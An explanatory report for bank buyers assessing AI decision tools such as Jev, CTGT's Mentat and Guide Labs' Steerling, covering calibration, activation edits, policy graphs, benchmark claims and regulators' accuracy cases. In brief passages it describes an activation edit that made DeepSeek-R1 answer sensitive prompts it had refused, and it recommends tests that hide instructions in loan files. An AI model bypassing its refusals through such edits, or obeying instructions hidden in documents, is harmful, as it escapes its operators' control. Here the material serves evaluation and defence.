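Jev could classify loan files with no risk of returning an unexpected label such as "pending". Thoughtworks' *Jev and the rise of decision models* quotes an engineer who says Jev lacks the injected randomness of ordinary language models. This removes sampling as a source of variation, but a bank would still have to test whether server load or an update changes the probabilities.

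A permitted answer can also be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* notes that Jev can misclassify, be misled by adversarial inputs, or take a question too literally. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe itself says that Jev counts unreliably, loses accuracy on questions that need several steps, and drifts when the data contain irrelevant material. These weaknesses would matter for loans. Ordinary code, for example, should count an applicant's credit accounts.

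TypeSafe trains Jev to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers with a probability of 90% should be right about 90% of the time. A bank can use these probabilities to decide which files go to an underwriter. In an outside test that Tech Trenches describes, Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 90% in 41.1% of 1,105 security cases, or about 454, and all of those answers were right. By the sample-size rule used for the loan edit, the true error rate for such answers could still be about 0.7%. Calibration also describes an average, so if the bank automatically accepts 1,000 labels that each have a probability of 95%, it should expect about 50 to be wrong.

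### Where an internal edit fits

The bank originally wanted to send every applicant with fewer than two credit accounts to an underwriter. If the credit bureau's data includes the number of accounts as a field, a one-line rule in code can do this without an internal edit. The rule also keeps working if someone changes the edit's strength or replaces the model.

An edit can still help with files that no simple rule identifies. An applicant might have three accounts that were all opened last month, or a long history abroad that appears only in a letter. The bank can steer the model towards "refer" on such files, test how often this works, and use rules for anything it has promised without exception. If the edit fails on a file that the rules don't cover, the model may make a poor judgement, but the bank won't have broken any of those promises.

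Constrained decoding creates a new risk for an edited model because it can hide the damage from an edit that is too strong. Such an edit may make the model produce nonsense, which the bank would normally notice. With only three tokens allowed, the damaged model still prints "approve", "decline" or "refer". The bank should log how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens before the software removed them. In the first loan example this was 1.9%. If it jumps to 40% after an edit, the bank should withdraw the edit, even if every label still looks normal.

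## Assessing a product that promises deterministic control

A bank that doesn't want to build its own edits and rules can look for a vendor that sells both. One candidate is CTGT, a San Francisco start-up that launched Mentat on 9 December 2025. Developers send Mentat the request they would otherwise send to a language model, and get back an answer that CTGT's software has steered, checked or both. The founder, Cyril Gorlla (2025), announced the product in *Launch HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Gorlla promised "deterministic control" over a model's behaviour and said that companies in finance and pharma need "audit-grade reliability".

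That promise combines four claims, and the published evidence for them varies a lot:

| Claim | Verdict | Best published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The edit's arithmetic is deterministic | Shown | The formula itself |
| The served output is repeatable | Unsupported at launch, plausible since October 2026 | Repeated runs of a CTGT compliance application |
| The system follows policy on every input | Unsupported | Scores of 70% and 96.5% on two public benchmarks |
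| An outsider can reconstruct each decision | Plausible for the policy checks, unsupported for the edits | The founder's description of the log |

The claim about arithmetic is true but modest. Mentat's published edit, $h' = h - \alpha(h \cdot v)v$, is the same removal formula the bank could use itself. Here too, a repeatable activation doesn't guarantee a repeatable label.

### What happens with closed models

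A commenter asked how CTGT could apply its method to Claude, since only Anthropic can access Claude's activations. Gorlla replied that for closed models CTGT instead uses a "policy graph", which needs no access to the weights. CTGT breaks a customer's documents, such as PDFs and Slack conversations, into elements such as forbidden words, key phrases and tone. Software follows the links between these elements in a fixed way to decide which policies apply to a piece of text.

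Gorlla told Kertai in *5 Q's with Cyril Gorlla, CEO of CTGT* that the software splits a model's answer into individual claims, checks each against the graph, and rewrites or removes only those that break a policy. He said it also logs which rules it applied and why.

This is a sensible design. If a loan letter offers a rate the applicant doesn't qualify for, an auditor can use the log to find the sentence and the rule it broke, whereas a steering log can show only that the activation's component along some direction shrank.

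CTGT's best customer example also comes from this part of the product. An insurance company's Claude model produced an industry code that was valid in general and passed Amazon's guardrails, but was not valid for the year of the claim. Gorlla says the policy engine caught it. CTGT could not have edited Claude's activations, because the model is closed. A table of valid codes for each year would catch the same error.

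But a fixed route through the graph doesn't make the whole check deterministic. Something first has to turn the manual into rules and the answer into claims, and either step can miss things. The rewriting is also a risk for the bank. If the model refuses a loan for one reason and the software replaces it with one the policy allows, the letter will comply with the policy but misinform the applicant. The bank should keep the original answer alongside the corrected one.

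It is harder to say what an auditor could reconstruct about the edits. Neither the launch post nor the interview mentions logging the vector, strength or layer for each request. When the same commenter asked which features the public service suppressed, Gorlla answered that the service ran the "base policy configuration" used for the benchmark results, along with some sample personas. Another commenter had found only a closed Google model in the documentation. A customer who tried Mentat on that model would have tested the graph, not the edits.

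### What the scores measure

CTGT reported that its approach raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 21% to 70% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. If CTGT used all of them, the model still answered about 245 questions wrong, down from about 645.

The starting score of 21% is strangely low. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, the best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully. On their single-answer multiple-choice version, random guessing gets a little over a fifth right. A 2025 model that scores no better than guessing may have had trouble with the answer format or the test set-up. If so, part of the gain could come from fixing that problem. Readers can't check this because the launch post does not give the version, the prompts or the scoring method.

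The post also reports 96.5% on HaluEval-QA, a benchmark of made-up answers, and correct answers to spatial questions that the unaided model failed. In the example, the model is given that Lerwick is 228 miles south-east of Tórshavn and must identify what lies 228 miles north-west of Lerwick. A rule that reverses compass directions would solve this without editing any activations. CTGT could run both the edits and the graph on GPT-OSS-120b but published no separate scores for them, so the 96.5% is weak evidence for either one.

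One commenter asked whether adding Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" text as a system prompt had really lowered every model's results, and nobody in the thread replied. That text is a general statement of principles. A fairer comparison would use a prompt written for the task, such as a warning that the questions contain popular myths. Cai and colleagues found that task-specific prompts often beat steering, so a buyer should insist on this comparison.

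Even the "right" answer can be disputed. One myth that "skeptical reasoning" can correct, according to the launch post, is that chameleons change colour for camouflage. A commenter objected that camouflage is one of the reasons they do, along with communication and temperature control. An edit that pushes a model to reject popular beliefs may also make it reject partly true ones.

CTGT's earlier work on a version of DeepSeek-R1 provides better evidence that its edits change behaviour. VentureBeat's *New method lets DeepSeek and other models answer sensitive questions* reports that the model answered 32% of 100 sensitive prompts before the edit and 96% after it. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the figures measure only how often the model answered, not whether its answers were correct. CTGT told VentureBeat that the remaining 4% involved extremely explicit content, whereas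 Gorlla told Kertai that the adjusted model had answered all 100.

The company's marketing goes well beyond these results. *CTGT*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, offers "mathematical certainty" and "zero margin for error". It also cites "96.5% prevention of hallucinations" from enterprise deployments, a figure that is incompatible with zero error under any definition. The launch post used the same number for accuracy on a public benchmark, which is a different quantity. If an unaided model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and the product reduces that to 3.5, accuracy is 96.5%, but the product has prevented only 65% of the errors. Preventing 96.5% of them would leave 0.35 errors in 100 answers.

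### CTGT's own test of repeatability

In October 2026, CTGT released Concordance, a free tool for finding out why an AI application makes different decisions on the same task. The experiment behind it is the company's most useful published evidence for a bank. Simplify's *CTGT*, a company profile that reprints VentureBeat's report, reports that CTGT ran a nine-page retail banking manual through its own compliance application four times. The application extracted 32, 31, 33 and 33 obligations, and all four lists differed. One list omitted a duty to escalate a serious issue to the head of compliance.

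The model was not to blame. CTGT ran Qwen3.8-27B on SGLang with deterministic inference switched on, and the model answered consistently on all 74 requests that recurred in identical form. The application was changing what it sent, in three ways:

- It put a new identifier for each upload into the prompts.
- It listed 30 routing options in varying order.
- It kept a register of topics that grew between runs and altered later prompts.

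The requests in one pair, each 12,525 characters long, differed only in four lines of identifiers. That difference was enough for the model to classify five rules for resolving conflicts as background information, and the application lost an obligation.

CTGT then used stable labels, sorted the list and gave each run a fresh environment. Five further runs each produced the same 34 obligations. Five matching runs are weak evidence by themselves, but CTGT had also found and removed the causes of the earlier variation. However, a working bank can't give each run a fresh environment, because its topic register grows with every manual it uploads. The bank should therefore repeat the experiment in an account that has been in use for months.

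The repeatability came from SGLang's kernels and improved application code, with no reported contribution from the activation edits. Gorlla told VentureBeat that "repeatable isn't necessarily the same as right", and when CTGT replayed the request behind one wrong classification, it got the same mistake eight times. According to Simplify, CTGT says it next needs to measure whether decisions stay faithful to a policy when the wording changes. Without that measurement, CTGT can't yet promise that its system follows policy on every input.

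In other work, CTGT has published a study that outsiders can check. In July 2026 it tested whether a model trained on DeepSeek's answers to finance problems would also pick up DeepSeek's political censorship. Gorlla's *Show HN* post says the company released all 152 pairs of test prompts, the scoring rubric and the code, and compared the AI judges' scores with 96 human scores. The trained models stayed within one point of their original models. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes limits, including that CTGT tested only one pairing of models. The study doesn't show whether Mentat works, but a similar release for Mentat would answer most of the questions about its scores.

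### A model designed for inspection

Guide Labs trains a model with named concepts built in, whereas CTGT looks for features in models that others have trained. Every prediction must pass through a "concept module", a layer that represents the text as a mixture of concepts a person can understand. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model of this kind in February, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company says it can trace any output to the relevant parts of the prompt, to concepts and to training data, and that users can turn concepts up or down without retraining.

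Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) shows the intended workflow. An engineer first finds the concepts and training documents behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, then suppresses those concepts while the model runs. The bank would likewise trace a wrong "approve" to a concept before deciding what to edit.

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that edits to ordinary models are fragile, partly because the combined effect of two edits may differ from the sum of their separate effects. This objection is fair even for the simple removal formula. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (2, 1) leaves (0, 1). If the bank then removes a second direction, (0.6, 0.8), the result is (−0.48, 0.36). The second edit has restored part of the first direction, with its sign reversed. A vendor that enforces several policies by editing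 activations should therefore test the edits together.

Steerling is easier to examine than Mentat because Guide Labs has released its weights for research and evaluation and described the method in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The public package covers tracing to concepts and to the prompt. Guide Labs asks users to get in touch for tracing to training data, so an outsider can't check that part of the promise with the package alone.

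A built-in concept doesn't guarantee a label either. The bank would still have to measure how often suppressing one sends a thin-credit file to an underwriter. It would also have to switch to an 8-billion-parameter model with a custom architecture, whereas CTGT's approach lets a bank keep the model it already uses. The standard Hugging Face library doesn't support the custom architecture, so the bank can't safely assume that vLLM's or SGLang's deterministic mode would work.

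### How authorities treat accuracy claims

US authorities have acted against several AI companies whose performance claims lacked support. None of the cases below involved CTGT.

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general's investigation found was probably inaccurate. To support such a rate with 95% confidence, a company would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would disclose what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor substantiate them.

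The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, took up a similar claim by Workado, which said its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the tool was trained mainly on academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on general text. Its final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. A benchmark score could be misleading in the same way if a vendor earns it on trivia questions and then advertises it to lenders.

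In another case, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

The FTC has since become more lenient in one respect. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with a product, so it offers little protection to a vendor that misstates its product's accuracy. But orders like these usually come years after a sale, and the bank is responsible for its own lending decisions in the meantime, so it needs the evidence before it signs.

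### What a buyer should request

Gorlla says CTGT's customers require the software to run on their own premises. That helps a buyer, who can then control the serving engine and capture activations. The bank should ask CTGT, or any similar vendor, for these documents:

- A list of the models the bank will use, stating whether the vendor edits activations, checks answers against a graph, rewrites them, or does several of these.
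- The hash, layer and strength of every edit, and a promise of notice before any of them changes.
- The policy graph in readable form. Each rule should link to the sentence in the bank's manual that it came from, and a separate list should show the sentences that produced no rule.
- The full benchmark results, including every question, prompt and answer, the scoring code, and the reason for leaving out any model. CTGT initially dropped two closed models from its TruthfulQA results, which Gorlla put down to a possible rate limit and later corrected.
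- A sample log for one decision, from the original answer to the corrected one.
- A written definition of every advertised figure, repeated in the contract.

An outside party should regularly store the log's latest hash, as with the bank's own edit record. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a witness that also stores the number of records. The witness can't detect an event that the software never logged, so the bank should compare the number of records with its own count of requests.

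It should then run its own tests, on files the vendor has never seen:

- Compare the plain model, a good prompt, the edits alone, the graph alone, and the full product.
- Upload the same manual several times, in both new and well-used accounts. Compare the resulting rules with each other and with a list that a compliance officer has made by hand.
- Submit the same loan files under different server loads and with new upload identifiers, and compare the complete requests as well as the labels.
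- Switch on several policies at once and look for ones that fail only in combination.
- Reword the files and hide instructions in them. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, includes both kinds of test in its kit for language-model applications, along with separate tests of components such as filters.
- Set the strength of every edit to zero while leaving the graph on. If the results are just as good, the bank can buy the graph without the edits and will have fewer changes to record and defend.
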